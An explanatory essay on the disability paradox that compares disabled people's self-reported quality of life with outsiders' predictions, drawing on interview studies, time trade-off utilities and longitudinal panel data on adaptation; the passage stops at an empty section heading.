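# The Disability Paradox and Outsiders' Misjudgment of Diminished Lives

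## What disabled people report about their lives and what others expect

The disability paradox is the gap between the quality of life that disabled people report and the lower quality that other people expect them to have. Researchers have found this gap for people with spinal-cord injuries, kidney failure and diseases that cause gradual paralysis. Many people with these conditions say their lives are good. Healthy people who imagine having the same conditions usually expect a much worse life, and some say they would rather not survive.

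"Paradox" is a loose word for the gap between what disabled people report about their lives and what others expect, since the gap involves no contradiction. *Disability and Well-Being*, an entry written for the *International Encyclopaedia of Ethics*, treats it as a notable piece of data that the two groups disagree about how good these lives are. Either group could be wrong, both could be, or they could be answering different questions. Which explanation is right matters because doctors and families choose treatments based partly on what they expect life to be like afterwards, and health services assign that life a numerical value when they decide what to pay for.

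The best-known studies deal mostly with physical conditions such as paralysis and kidney failure, and their results may not apply to other disabilities. Blindness, Down syndrome and depression presumably all count as disabilities, but they are unlikely to affect people's lives in the same way. Depression, for example, involves sadness more or less by definition.

### What the numbers measure

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it. Most philosophers accept some version of one of three theories about what it consists in. Hedonists think it is pleasant experience and the absence of unpleasant experience. Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think certain things, such as knowledge, friendship or achievement, are good for a person even if she takes no particular pleasure in them and never wanted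 them.

Suppose a keen cyclist loses the use of her legs, takes up chess, and after a few years enjoys her days as much as she ever did. A hedonist will say she is now as well off as before, even if she suffered in between. A desire theorist's answer will depend on whether she still longs to cycle. Someone who holds an objective-list theory may count the loss of physical achievement against her life even if she has stopped missing it. All three can believe her when she says she enjoys her life, but they disagree about how far her enjoyment determines how well her life is going.

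Survey researchers mostly ask people how they are doing without trying to settle this dispute. Some ask people to rate their life satisfaction, meaning their overall judgment of their lives, usually on a numbered scale. Others ask people whether their quality of life is excellent, good or poor, or ask about their recent moods. All of these answers are self-reports. An outsider estimate is a judgment of the same thing by someone who does not have the condition.

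To compare diseases, health economists use a single number called a health-state utility, which is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. A common way to measure it is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to choose between ten years in some condition, such as paralysis from the waist down, and a shorter time in full health, with death following in either case. The interviewer varies the shorter time until the respondent has no preference. The utility is then the time in full health divided by the time in the condition, so a respondent who has no preference at seven years gives a utility of 7/10, or 0.7. A separate version of the question, for conditions that people consider worse than death, gives numbers below zero. Multiplying a utility by a length of time gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so ten years at 0.7 amount to seven QALYs.

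The formula assumes that a year is worth the same whenever it comes, but many people care less about distant years than near ones. They give up the last few of the ten years more readily, so their answers make the condition look worse than they think it is.

In a time trade-off, people say how many years of life they would give up for better health. Research on the paradox often uses this method because patients can answer about their own condition, and doctors or members of the public can answer about a condition they only imagine. But the answers don't measure how content people are. A man might be perfectly happy in his wheelchair and still give up two years out of ten to walk again. His life satisfaction would then be high and his utility 0.8, and the two would be consistent.

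### Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews

The usual reference for the term is Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*. They asked why many people with serious and persistent disabilities report a good or excellent quality of life when most outside observers think their daily lives undesirable. They held semi-structured interviews (set topics, with room to follow up an answer) with 153 disabled people. Of the respondents with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% called their quality of life good or excellent. The interviewees had a range of physical disabilities, according to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, a British study. Its researchers had similarly found in earlier work that over 70% of stroke survivors, most of them with some remaining disability, rated their health good or excellent.

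Albrecht and Devlieger compare the 54.3% of disabled interviewees who reported a good or excellent quality of life with the 80 to 85% of people without disabilities who report that they are satisfied or very satisfied. By that standard, the disabled interviewees do noticeably worse, by roughly 25 to 30 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions, and because the interviews served mainly to find out how people explain their lives rather than to estimate a percentage for a whole population. Still, a difference of that size is hard to attribute to wording alone.

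The 54.3% is surprising only in comparison with what outsiders expect, and Albrecht and Devlieger had no matching percentage for outsiders because all 153 of their interviewees were disabled. They relied instead on earlier research on attitudes. Hoppe (2013), in *Chronic Illness as a Source of Happiness*, quotes their summary that the general population does not think disabled people "have a very good quality of life". Hoppe also notes that they use "paradox" in two senses. In the first, people report good lives despite heavy restrictions. In the second, the public, including doctors and other health workers, assumes that these lives are poor, although most of the people living them disagree.

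Their explanation is that quality of life depends on balance. Interviewees who called their lives good had found an equilibrium between body, mind and spirit, and had built harmonious relationships with the people and surroundings they depended on. Those who called their lives poor said they lacked these things. Pain, fatigue and loss of control were associated with lower ratings. The explanation is plausible but somewhat hard to test, because a person who thinks her life is going well will probably also say that she feels in balance. "Balance" may then be little more than another name for good quality of life.

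*A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people who live with a feeding tube and ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles), rejects the explanation for a different reason. On its reading, Albrecht and Devlieger claim that people weigh the good against the bad and report the result. The people with ALS did not do this. When asked about their quality of life, they named the good things they still had and did not compare the present with life before the illness. Constant pain, fatigue or being unable to communicate made life worse by getting in the way of good experiences. If that is right, "my life is good" may mean "there are good things in it", which is true and important but is not an overall score that should be compared with another person's.

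One of Hoppe's interviews illustrates the percentages. Sarah, a 57-year-old former doctor in Dublin, has multiple sclerosis, spends most of the day in bed and relies on eight carers. She no longer likes going out for meals because someone has to feed her. She listens to the radio a lot, sees friends often, and goes out in an electric wheelchair to family gatherings or for an ice cream. When some carers turned up unannounced as she was leaving, she told them to make an appointment. She told Hoppe that people tend to think you don't have a life just because you are in a wheelchair. Overall, she says she leads a good life. Hoppe, an anthropologist who had come to learn how people experience illness, left feeling sorry for her and doubting that she was as happy as she said.

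### Koch's objection

Koch (2000) replied to Albrecht and Devlieger in the same journal with *The illusion of paradox*, which questioned whether there was any paradox. According to the summary of his reply in *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, a study of disabled Australians, social support, money, personal outlook or ways of coping could account for the good reports. The reports are surprising only to someone who already believes that the state of a person's body more or less determines how good her life is.

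Koch (2005), in *Quality of Life and the Problem with QALY Researchers*, argued against two teams who were trying to explain why patients rate their conditions higher than healthy people do. Quality of life, he wrote, depends on age, education, work, goals, family, income and social support, and, for people with such conditions, also on things like kerb cuts and transport. A description of a physical condition leaves out nearly all of this, so nobody can predict quality of life from it. Healthy respondents have also never lived with the condition, so "they judge out of ignorance". He compared them to a dating teenager trying to understand a successful twenty-year marriage. Koch considered the word "disability" prejudicial and wrote of "persons of difference" instead.

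Koch accepts that disabled people rate their lives higher than outsiders expect, and his complaint that outsiders get these lives wrong depends on it. He disputes which side's view needs explaining. One of the two teams had listed eight ways in which patients adapt to their condition, as if their contentment were odd. Koch thinks the odd thing is the confidence of people who have never lived with such a condition. This seems right as far as it goes, since a disagreement between two groups gives no reason to start by explaining away the view of the group with the experience.

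The claim that bodily condition tells us little about quality of life is harder to defend. If it told us nothing, disabled and non-disabled people should report roughly equal lives on average, and in Albrecht and Devlieger's figures they do not. Koch could answer that the two groups also differ in income, work and access, and that these differences explain the gap. Some evidence supports him. *Quality of life of patients with traumatic spinal cord injuries* (Mugisa, Kironde and Mwaka, 2023) surveyed 103 patients at a large Ugandan hospital and found that 87.4% had a poor overall quality of life. Nearly three-quarters were unemployed, 62.1% had no steady income, and 84.5% had medical complications. Employment was associated with quality of life. But the patients were on average less than two years past their injury, and without a comparison group of uninjured Ugandans of similar means, the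 study cannot show how much of their poor quality of life came from the injury and how much from poverty. It does show that high ratings after spinal injury are not universal.

Peter Ubel, a physician and a member of one of the teams that Koch had criticised, replied in the same issue with *Thoughts on Koch's Postulates* (Ubel, 2005). He agreed that much of the public holds terrible views of life with a disability. When he once presented evidence to his colleagues that chronically ill and disabled people report about as much happiness as healthy people, one of the leaders of his institution congratulated him on showing how deeply these people were in denial. But Ubel thought the gap between the public's views and these reports deserved study. Most of his patients, however they felt about their lives, clearly wanted his help to improve their health and function, and a substantial minority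 had mood disorders and chaos in their lives because of their illness. He also thought medicine needed numbers, however imprecise, to tell what a treatment achieves.

He then described his own case. He had loved playing the piano for thirty-odd years, but a strain injury in both arms stopped him for six to nine months. During that time he read, listened to music and dictated his papers, and by any measure his life was as good as ever. When his hands healed, he returned to the piano with new passion, and he had no doubt that learning a Liszt sonata improved his life.

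Ubel had been content without the piano, yet he was still glad to have it back. Koch's argument has no obvious way to explain this, because Ubel knew the condition and was not being asked to guess about it. His gladness looks odd on a purely hedonist view unless playing added some pleasure that was not reflected in his ratings, but desire and objective-list theories can easily explain it. His case also suggests why a patient's life satisfaction can match a healthy person's while her time trade-off answer stays well below 1.

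### Spinal injury and dialysis

In the comparison people quote most often in this field, 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia (paralysis of the arms and legs) rated their quality of life average or better, while only 17% of "their ER doctors, nurses, and technicians" thought their own would be if they acquired quadriplegia. The comparison appears in these terms at the top of Gill (1999), *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, a fact sheet that the disability-rights group Not Dead Yet compiled with her to argue against the idea that it is reasonable to want to die when one has an extensive disability.

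The numbers, from *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (Gerhart and colleagues, 1994), are accurate, but the word "their" is misleading because nothing suggests that these staff had treated these survivors. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 233 emergency nurses, technicians and doctors at three major trauma centres, and 153 completed it. The survivors were a separate group of 128 people with high-level injuries, whose ratings came from earlier research. The 17% is based on staff imagining their own lives with a severe spinal injury, while the 86% is based on survivors rating the lives they actually had.

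| Question | Emergency staff, imagining their own injury | Survivors, about their own lives |
|---|---|---|
| Average or better quality of life | 17% | 86% |
| Glad to be alive | 18% | 92% |

The study compares emergency department staff's predictions of how they would feel after breaking their necks with reports from other people who had done so. The staff might be right about themselves, but it would be strange if they were so much more fragile than the people who were injured.

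A more serious worry is that the 128 survivors do not include people who died early or who felt too low to fill in a survey. Counting them could easily lower the 86% figure, but it would take a remarkable number of missing people to lower it to 17%. About 110 of the 128 survivors reported an average or better life. For those 110 to be only 17% of everyone injured, roughly 520 people would have to be missing, four for every one in the sample, and all of them would have to have had a below-average life.

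"Average" is also ambiguous, because a survivor may compare himself with other injured people and a nurse with her present self. "Glad to be alive" does not depend on a comparison group in that way, and the gap there is even larger, 92% against 18%. But it is an easier standard to meet, since a person with a hard life can still be glad to be alive.

If they suffered a severe injury themselves, 22% of the emergency staff would want nothing done to ensure their survival, and another 23% would want only pain relief. Gerhart and Corbet, in a discussion of bias among health professionals, combine these into 45% and report that only 22% would want every measure necessary to survive. They also point out that emergency staff see survivors in the earliest stages of injury, when life presumably looks worst.

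Dialysis uses a machine to filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. In Sackett and Torrance (1978), *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public*, patients on dialysis rated their quality of life higher than the general population rated it. *Disability and Well-Being* reports the patients' rating as 0.52 and the general population's as 0.32, on a utility scale from 0 to 1. If the ratings are read as time trade-offs, a patient would find ten years on dialysis about as good as 5.2 years in full health, and a member of the public would find them about as good as 3.2 years.

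On a scale where full health is 1, the public puts the loss from living on dialysis at 0.68 and patients put it at 0.48. If the patients are right, the public overstates the loss by about two-fifths. But patients also see a large loss, valuing a year on dialysis at only about half a healthy year. The emergency staff were much further off, since most of them expected a life that few survivors recognised.

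Sackett and Torrance's method is also relevant to Koch's complaint. They gave written scenarios to a random sample of the public, describing each condition's physical, social and emotional characteristics, its limitations and its duration rather than only listing physical deficits. Koch would still object that healthy respondents were relying on someone else's summary. The ratings varied with the respondent's own health, the duration of the condition and the label the researchers gave it. Because the label affected the ratings, they probably reflect, in part, the public's idea of the disease rather than the life described in the scenario.

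### Two comparisons that people confuse

The figures usually quoted from the three studies are all called the disability paradox, but they measure different things. What disabled people report about their lives can be compared with what outsiders expect, or with what non-disabled people report about their own lives.

| Study | Disabled people's own reports | Outsiders' estimates | Non-disabled people's own reports |
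|---|---|---|---|
| Albrecht and Devlieger | 54.3% good or excellent | – | 80–85% satisfied or very satisfied |
| Gerhart and colleagues | 86% average or better | 17% average or better | – |
| Sackett and Torrance | 0.52 | 0.32 | – |

*Disability and Well-Being* takes the evidence to show that disabled people tend to report somewhat lower well-being than non-disabled people, but much higher well-being than non-disabled people predict for them. The large gap between disabled people and outsiders (86% against 17%) therefore does not show that disabled people are as satisfied as everybody else, or that disability makes no difference to how well a life goes. Disabled people's lower reported satisfaction also does not show that outsiders' predictions were accurate.

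According to *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS*, people with ALS who have severe paralysis often rate their quality of life as high, and the general public, carers and doctors with little experience of the disease may all underestimate it. Yet *Quality of life and depression in patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* compared 314 patients with healthy people in three countries and found that the patients rated their lives lower in every country. Some smaller studies had found no such difference. Results also vary with the questionnaire used. Questionnaires that concentrate on health and physical ability usually show quality of life falling as ALS advances, while those that ask for the person's own overall view show that it can stay positive.

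Below the 86% and 17% figures, Gill's fact sheet cites studies that found no difference between disabled and non-disabled people. One from 1973 found that 190 physically disabled people and 195 able-bodied people did not differ in life satisfaction, frustration or mood. In one from 1991, elderly paralysed veterans even rated their quality of life higher than men of similar age without disabilities did. These studies deserve some weight, but a group campaigning against assisted suicide chose them, and failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists when the groups are small. With about 190 people in each group, a conventional test would miss a true difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) about half the time. Hoppe, who is sceptical of the paradox, cites research that found lower life satisfaction among disabled people, especially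 those with several disabilities, and lower quality of life among people with multiple sclerosis than in the general population.

In a 1990 study that the fact sheet also lists, people in rehabilitation after a spinal-cord injury rated themselves about as depressed as the general population did, but hospital staff consistently overestimated how depressed they were. The staff knew the patients, so knowing someone evidently does not guarantee a correct estimate. Estimates like theirs are called proxy ratings, meaning ratings of a particular person by a relative, carer or clinician.

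Even a well-measured difference between disabled and non-disabled people may not be due entirely to disability, because the two groups may have differed in income, age or health before anyone became disabled. A single survey cannot separate those earlier differences from the effects of disability, so researchers have to follow the same people from before the disability begins to some years after.

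## How well-being changes after a disability begins

Adaptation is the recovery of well-being after a loss, as people learn new skills, take up new goals or get used to the change. Because it takes time, a survey that questions people only once cannot detect it. If such a survey finds that disabled people rate their lives one point lower than other people do, their ratings may have fallen three points and regained two, or fallen one point and stayed there.

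Researchers can tell these two cases apart with panel surveys, which interview the same people year after year. Some respondents in a large panel become disabled while the survey is running, so researchers have their earlier answers and don't need to rely on their memory of how happy they used to be. The interviews also cover work, money and many other topics, and respondents aren't chosen for having a disability, which might affect how they describe their lives.

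### The lottery winners and the accident victims

The popular belief that people get over almost anything usually rests on weaker evidence. *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) compared 22 major lottery winners, 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. Many people think it found that winners and accident victims both return to their old level of happiness within about two years.

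*How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (Hiller 2023), a philosopher's review of the research, goes back to the original figures from Brickman and his colleagues' study of accident victims. About a year after their injuries, the victims rated their present happiness at 2.96 on a scale with a maximum of 5, and recalled their past happiness as 4.41. That is a large drop, though 2.96 is still above the scale's midpoint of 2.5 and higher than the researchers had expected. Over the years, later accounts seem to have changed the finding that the victims were less unhappy than expected into a claim that they were as happy as before.

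The accident victims' 4.41 rating of their past happiness may be too high, since a person a year into paralysis may remember the old life as better than it was. But they also scored significantly lower than the controls, a comparison that doesn't depend on memory. The evidence about lottery winners is weak too. The winners scored higher than the controls, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with 22 people in each group a conventional test would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about three times in five. The study also measured each person's happiness only once, so it could not show whether anyone's happiness recovered over time.

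### Two analyses of the same panels

Richard Lucas (2007) used national panel surveys from Germany and Britain to study whether life satisfaction recovers after a long-term disability begins. The German panel included 679 people who acquired a disability, followed for an average of about seven years before it began and seven after. The British panel included 272, followed for about three and a half years before and five after. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and then recovered very little. If scores follow a bell curve, the smaller drop would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 35th percentile, and the larger drop to about the 10th.

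In the German data, as Hiller describes them, people with a mild disability lost very little well-being, while people with moderate to severe disabilities lost a lot. Lucas then controlled for employment and income, which explained a small part of the drop. Even with these controls, disabled respondents were half a standard deviation below their own starting level, and he saw no sign of recovery over time.

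Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), two economists who used the same panels, disagreed. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, they worked mainly with British survey answers from 1996 to 2004, which rated life satisfaction from 1 to 7. Among people who described themselves as too sick or disabled to work, they counted those who could still do housework, climb stairs, dress and walk for ten minutes as moderately disabled, and those unable to do one or more of these as severely disabled. Life satisfaction averaged 5.28 for non-disabled people, 4.69 for the moderately disabled and 4.05 for the severely disabled.

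Among 61 people who became disabled and remained so for at least two more years, the average well-being score was about 4.8 in the two years before the disability began, 3.7 in the year it began and 4.1 two years later. That looks like a partial recovery, but with so few people the rise from 3.7 to 4.1 could easily be chance. Among ten people disabled by accidents, the average fell by nearly two points and then regained slightly more than half of that, though this recovery is even less certain.

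The 61 people were already about half a point below the non-disabled average before they became disabled. So comparing disabled and non-disabled people at a single point in time overstates the effect of disability, unless the 61 people's health was already failing in those earlier years. Oswald and Powdthavee think that disability is more common among disadvantaged people and that it sometimes follows a slow decline in health.

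To use everyone in the panel, about 16,800 people, they fitted an equation. Leaving out the controls for age, income, marriage and so on, it is:

life satisfaction = a + b₁ × (disabled now) + b₂ × (share of the last three years disabled) + b₃ × (disabled now × share of the last three years disabled)

Someone who has just become disabled has no past disability, so only b₁ applies. For someone who is still disabled after three full years, the effect is b₁ + b₂ + b₃. For severe disability, b₁ was −0.600, b₂ was −0.055 and b₃ was 0.249. The loss of well-being is therefore 0.60 points at first and about 0.41 after three years, so people regain roughly a third of what they lost.

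| Analysis of the British panel | Severity | Loss at first | Loss after three years | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects, all respondents | Moderate | 0.41 | 0.20 | about half |
| Fixed effects, all respondents | Severe | 0.60 | 0.41 | about a third |
| Fixed effects, only people who stayed throughout | Moderate | 0.35 | 0.04 | about nine-tenths |
| Fixed effects, only people who stayed throughout | Severe | 0.64 | 0.23 | nearly two-thirds |
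| Random effects, all respondents | Moderate | 0.63 | 0.77 | none |
| Random effects, all respondents | Severe | 0.96 | 1.06 | none |

The last two rows at least partly explain why Lucas found so little recovery. A fixed-effects analysis compares each person only with himself in other years. A random-effects analysis also compares people with one another, and Oswald and Powdthavee consider Lucas's method closer to random effects.

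The choice between random and fixed effects matters because people with years of disability behind them differ from others in ways the survey doesn't record. For someone who was disabled for the last three years but no longer is, the random-effects estimate of well-being is 0.66 points below that of a similar person with no such history. The fixed-effects estimate is only 0.06 points below the person's own usual level. Most of the 0.66 is apparently a difference between people that has little to do with how long they have been disabled. A random-effects analysis counts it as an effect of long disability, which can hide a real recovery.

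This is a good reason to prefer the fixed-effects estimates, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Oswald and Powdthavee still found recovery when they tried a multi-level analysis of the German panel, the type of method Lucas used. But only 248 people qualified for that check, and some of them had stopped being disabled, which made the test more likely to show recovery. Oswald and Powdthavee admit they cannot be certain why their results differ from Lucas's.

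The size of the recovery also moves around uncomfortably. In Britain it rises when the analysis includes only people who stayed in the panel throughout. In Germany the same restriction makes it smaller. And some of what looks like adaptation may be healing, since a person can stay too disabled to work while her body improves. Oswald and Powdthavee's answer is that other people in the sample were getting worse, which is fair, but nobody knows whether the two cancel out. (People may also come to use the rating scale differently, which is a separate problem.)

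Although the two studies reach different conclusions, neither supports the idea that people with severe disabilities normally return to their earlier level of well-being. Even in the estimates for all respondents that favour recovery, severely disabled people are still about 0.4 points down after three years, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Averages also hide considerable differences in how far people adapt, as Lucas stressed in a review, *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*.

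### Later panels

The economist Ricardo Pagán-Rodríguez did find a more or less complete return in a 2012 study of German men. Five years after onset, their life satisfaction was not significantly different from its level three years before onset. Hiller is inclined to discount this, for reasons that seem right. Pagán-Rodríguez counted people as disabled if they reported poor health two years running, and this group made up 63% of his disabled sample. He also kept people in the sample after their disability had ended. A man who recovers from a two-year illness will probably feel better, but this tells us little about living with a permanent impairment.

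An Australian panel gave results closer to Lucas's. According to Hiller, Jones, Mavromaras and colleagues (2018), in *The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well-being*, found a dramatic drop in life satisfaction at onset that did not reverse during the study. In a more recent British panel of working-age people from 2009 to 2018, Poole (2022) found that severity, measured by the number of areas of life in which a person had substantial difficulty, had the biggest influence on how much well-being changed. Severe but short-lived disabilities lowered life satisfaction by around half a point out of 7 in the year they began, close to Oswald and Powdthavee's 0.60.

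The longest recent follow-up is the study of disabled Australians, *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, from 2024. Its researchers took 3,724 people who reported a disability in 2011 and tracked them until 2021. They then sorted them statistically into groups whose scores followed similar paths:

| Path over ten years | Share of people |
|---|---|
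| High throughout | 33.0% |
| Moderate and improving | 18.9% |
| Moderate and deteriorating | 11.6% |
| Low throughout | 36.5% |

The deteriorating group, largely older people outside the workforce, began almost level with the high group but had fallen below the improving group after six years. People with a psychosocial disability (one involving mental health) had about six times the odds of following the low path rather than the high one, compared with people without such a disability. The figure for physical disability was about three and a half. Richer and better-educated people were less likely to be on the low path.

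This study can't show whether the fifth who improved had adapted to disability. It began with people already disabled in 2011, many of them presumably for years, so it has no earlier scores to compare with. The score is a health-state utility calculated from answers about physical functioning, pain, energy, mood and social life, so a woman who cannot climb stairs scores lower however content she is. People also moved in and out of disability. A quarter of those with a single condition in one year reported none the next. Disability became less common in the improving group over the decade, so many of its members may have got better rather than adapted. The study is more useful for showing that, over ten years, some disabled people do well, some do badly throughout, and others improve or decline.

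### Hiller's conclusions

Hiller searched the literature for studies since 2000 that compared disabled people in general with non-disabled people, found ten in Western countries, and added studies of thirteen specific conditions. He concluded that disabled people have significantly lower well-being on average than non-disabled people, and that the difference lasts but is smaller for people with some congenital disabilities (those present from birth). He also concluded that ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people and society's failure to accommodate them, probably doesn't account for all of the difference, and that disabled people in wealthy countries still typically lead good lives.

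The evidence that disabled people have lower well-being on average is strong. Every general study Hiller found that questioned people at one point in time supported this, as did most studies of single conditions. But the studies use many different measures and definitions of disability, and the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who has since examined much of the same evidence, is more sceptical that they agree. In the Blog of the APA's *How Disability Affects Well-being*, Hiller wonders whether it is worth asking about disability as a whole. His example is that people with spinal-cord injuries have a substantially lower quality of life on average than people with schizophrenia, which few outsiders would guess.

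Whether disabled people typically have good lives depends a lot on the severity of the disability and on what counts as good. In a large 1990 survey that Hiller cites, more than two-thirds of disabled people were satisfied or very satisfied with their lives. The share who were at least somewhat satisfied was 86% among people with slight disabilities, 80% with moderate, 61% with somewhat severe and 49% with very severe ones. In the British panel, people with four or more years of serious disability averaged 4.16 out of 7. As Hiller points out, this is above the midpoint of 4, but an average so close to it must include many people who were dissatisfied. The claim that these lives are typically good holds comfortably for disabled people as a group but only barely for the most severely disabled people in the British panel, whose disabilities also kept them out of work.

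### How much of the loss comes from society

If disabled people lose well-being mainly because employers turn them away and buildings keep them out, the well-being figures are weak evidence about the effects of disability itself. Some studies seem to strongly support this social explanation. According to Hiller, Emerson and colleagues found in 2012 that young disabled Australians had lower well-being than their peers. The gap shrank by 74% on one measure and 54% on another after they adjusted for background, adversity, and economic and social resources. In a 2020 British study, Emerson and colleagues attributed 73% of the gap to social factors.

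The figures do not show that ableism causes 73% of the loss and the body 27%. Hiller's chronic migraines have kept him from social events that no change in society would have let him attend, yet a statistical model would count his absences as a social factor. Some impairments also make a job harder to hold even with a fair employer. Both points suggest that 73% is too high an estimate of ableism's share. But surveys of this kind rarely measure stigma, inaccessible streets or the strain of being stared at, so any loss from these is included in the remaining 27%.

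Such models also cannot detect the effect of growing up in a society that prizes physical ability, where people form preferences that a disability will frustrate. Hiller accepts that a less ableist society would probably make adaptation easier, but he doubts it would remove the whole loss.

Comparing countries avoids some of these problems. Van Campen and van Santvoort studied 21 European countries in 2013 and found that disabled people had lower emotional well-being and life satisfaction in every one. The gap was smaller in wealthier countries with more generous support, which strongly suggests that social arrangements matter. Even in Finland, where disabled people did best, their emotional well-being was about half a standard deviation below average.

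The gap could be smaller than that Finnish figure, because Finland is presumably not free of ableism and the survey included people hampered by illness in daily life and people in the difficult first years of a disability. Van Campen and van Santvoort also found that low vitality explained more of the gap than work or social contacts did. Hiller treats this as evidence that much of the loss comes from the disability itself, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a sample that counts ill people as disabled will include many people with little energy.

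In *Explaining the disability paradox* (2012), Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues analysed a telephone survey of 18,760 people in Switzerland. They drew a network that linked two factors only if they remained associated after everything else in the survey was taken into account. Impairments, including pain, had no direct link to how people rated their health. The connections all ran through circumstances such as social support, marriage, age and paid work, and then through what people could do, such as shopping or using public transport. The researchers illustrate this with two invented men. Tim uses a wheelchair but has no limitations, thanks to his wife's help and good equipment. Bob is isolated, cannot find work because of his age and is limited in many areas. They conclude that the paradox "seems to dissolve" once such circumstances are considered.

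This overstates the result. The method is designed to keep false links out of the network, so it may well omit some true ones. The impairments included obesity, poor sleep and lack of energy, and more than 70% of respondents had at least one, so most of them were not disabled in the usual sense. Because the survey took place at one time, the network would look the same whether a man's impairment isolated him or years of poverty damaged his health and caused the impairment. Perceived health also differs from life satisfaction.

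Studies repeatedly link work and social support to well-being among disabled people. Vaitsiakhovich, Landes and Monnat (2024), in *Differences in Happiness and Perceived Meaning in Life between U.S. Working-Age Adults*, found that Americans who have difficulty eating, dressing or using the toilet without help were less likely than others to be happy or to feel that their lives had meaning. They were also less likely to receive social support. The evidence on income is less consistent. In the Australian panel that Jones and colleagues used, people were as satisfied with their incomes by the ninth year as they had been before their disability, but their life satisfaction had not recovered.

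None of the large studies Hiller reviewed separates ableism from other causes of lower well-being in a systematic way. He makes the modest claim that ableism is not the whole explanation. The best support for this is that pain and poor sleep lower well-being in several of the conditions he looked at. Even pain is partly a social matter, because good medical care relieves some of it, but it would be strange to blame society for all pain. We don't know how much of the loss comes from society and how much from the body, and the proportions surely differ between a deaf person and someone with rheumatoid arthritis.

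### Pain, progression and age at onset

In rheumatoid arthritis, pain and reduced physical function are associated with a lower quality of life. Multiple sclerosis disturbs sleep, which lowers well-being. Migraine severely lowers quality of life, and chronic migraine lowers it more than occasional attacks do. A person who loses the use of her legs can find new hobbies, but pain and exhaustion make those less enjoyable too.

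People with progressive conditions have to keep adapting to new losses, as in Huntington's disease, while someone with a stable spinal injury adjusts to one large change. Hiller found considerably lower quality of life in people with Huntington's and in people with advanced Parkinson's disease. Defenders of a more cheerful view often cite Frederick and Loewenstein's 1999 review of adaptation, but Frederick and Loewenstein also noted there that people do not adapt fully to progressive conditions such as multiple sclerosis. Panel studies usually combine stable and progressive conditions, so few people may have a recovery close to the average of a third.

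Age at onset also matters. The ten-year Australian study cites earlier work in which people who became disabled when young or old had steeper falls in life satisfaction than people disabled in mid-life, even though the young have more time to adjust and fewer settled habits to lose. In a 2015 study that Hiller lists, adults who had injured their spinal cords as children were less satisfied and more depressed than uninjured adults, partly because they slept poorly.

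### Being born with a condition

Researchers cannot compare well-being before and after the onset of a disability in people born with one, so they compare these people with others. In a 1992 study, people with congenital disabilities had an average life satisfaction of 5.30, compared with 4.97 for people who had acquired theirs. Two studies of adults with spina bifida, a condition in which the spine does not form properly before birth, found no difference in life satisfaction between them and other adults. A study of adults with cerebral palsy, which affects movement from early life, found the same.

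A plausible explanation is that these adults had built their interests and sense of self around the bodies they had. A cyclist who loses the use of her legs has to give up cycling, whereas someone who never walked never organised her life around it. If this is right, much of the loss after an acquired disability comes from having wanted and expected something else, and less from the impairment itself. That would fit the partial recovery Oswald and Powdthavee found, since wants and expectations can change, though slowly.

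Evidence on congenital disabilities is limited and comes mostly from small studies of single conditions, because the large general studies either leave these disabilities out or don't separate them from acquired ones. A pooled analysis from 2021 found that children and teenagers with cerebral palsy report a much lower quality of life than their peers, and pain and bad sleep are among the causes. People with moderate to complex congenital heart disease also report a lower quality of life. Survival may also affect the adult results. In one group of people with spina bifida, half had died by the age of 28.5, and those who live long enough to answer an adult survey probably have milder forms.

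Most disabled people were not born with their disability. About 13% of Americans living outside institutions report a disability, but fewer than 1% of children under five have one. In panel studies, the well-being of people who become disabled does not, on average, fully return to its earlier level.

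## Why outsiders expect worse lives than people report

A serious disability usually reduces a person's well-being, but by far less than outsiders expect. The most common explanation is that people make mistakes when they imagine living with a condition they have never had.

Suppose an interviewer asks a healthy woman how happy she would be if she were paralysed from the waist down. She pictures the condition, probably as a wheelchair, and thinks about what she would lose, such as running or her third-floor flat. She imagines how she would feel during the first days in hospital, then assumes she would feel more or less that way for the rest of her life. People needn't take these steps in this order, and some surely jump straight to "I couldn't bear it", but each step can mislead those who take it.

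Outsiders usually know little about living with a disease, so they fill in the gaps with whatever they already believe about it. That is presumably why the label on Sackett and Torrance's scenarios changed the ratings. When outsiders think about losses, they leave out everything that would stay the same. The first days in hospital are also a poor guide to the years that follow. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), Schkade and Kahneman warned that people who judge what it is like to be paraplegic by imagining becoming paraplegic will exaggerate the long-term effect.

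*Affective forecasting* (2025), a Happier Lives Institute review of research on how people predict their feelings, describes two relevant errors. People tend to overestimate how long their reaction to an event will last, which is called durability bias. They also tend to exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones, which is called projection bias. A woman who loves running might imagine missing it for forty years if she could no longer run, although by the tenth year she may care more about something else.

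Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that people overestimate how long they will feel bad after being denied tenure or after a romance ends, an error called durability bias. They argue that after a setback people work hard to see it in a less painful light, mostly without noticing. Because they don't notice, they don't allow for this when they predict how they will feel after the next one. There is also evidence that intense feelings fade faster than mild ones. If that holds for serious injuries, the horror people feel in the first week is an especially poor guide to how they will feel in the tenth year.

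### California and the Midwest

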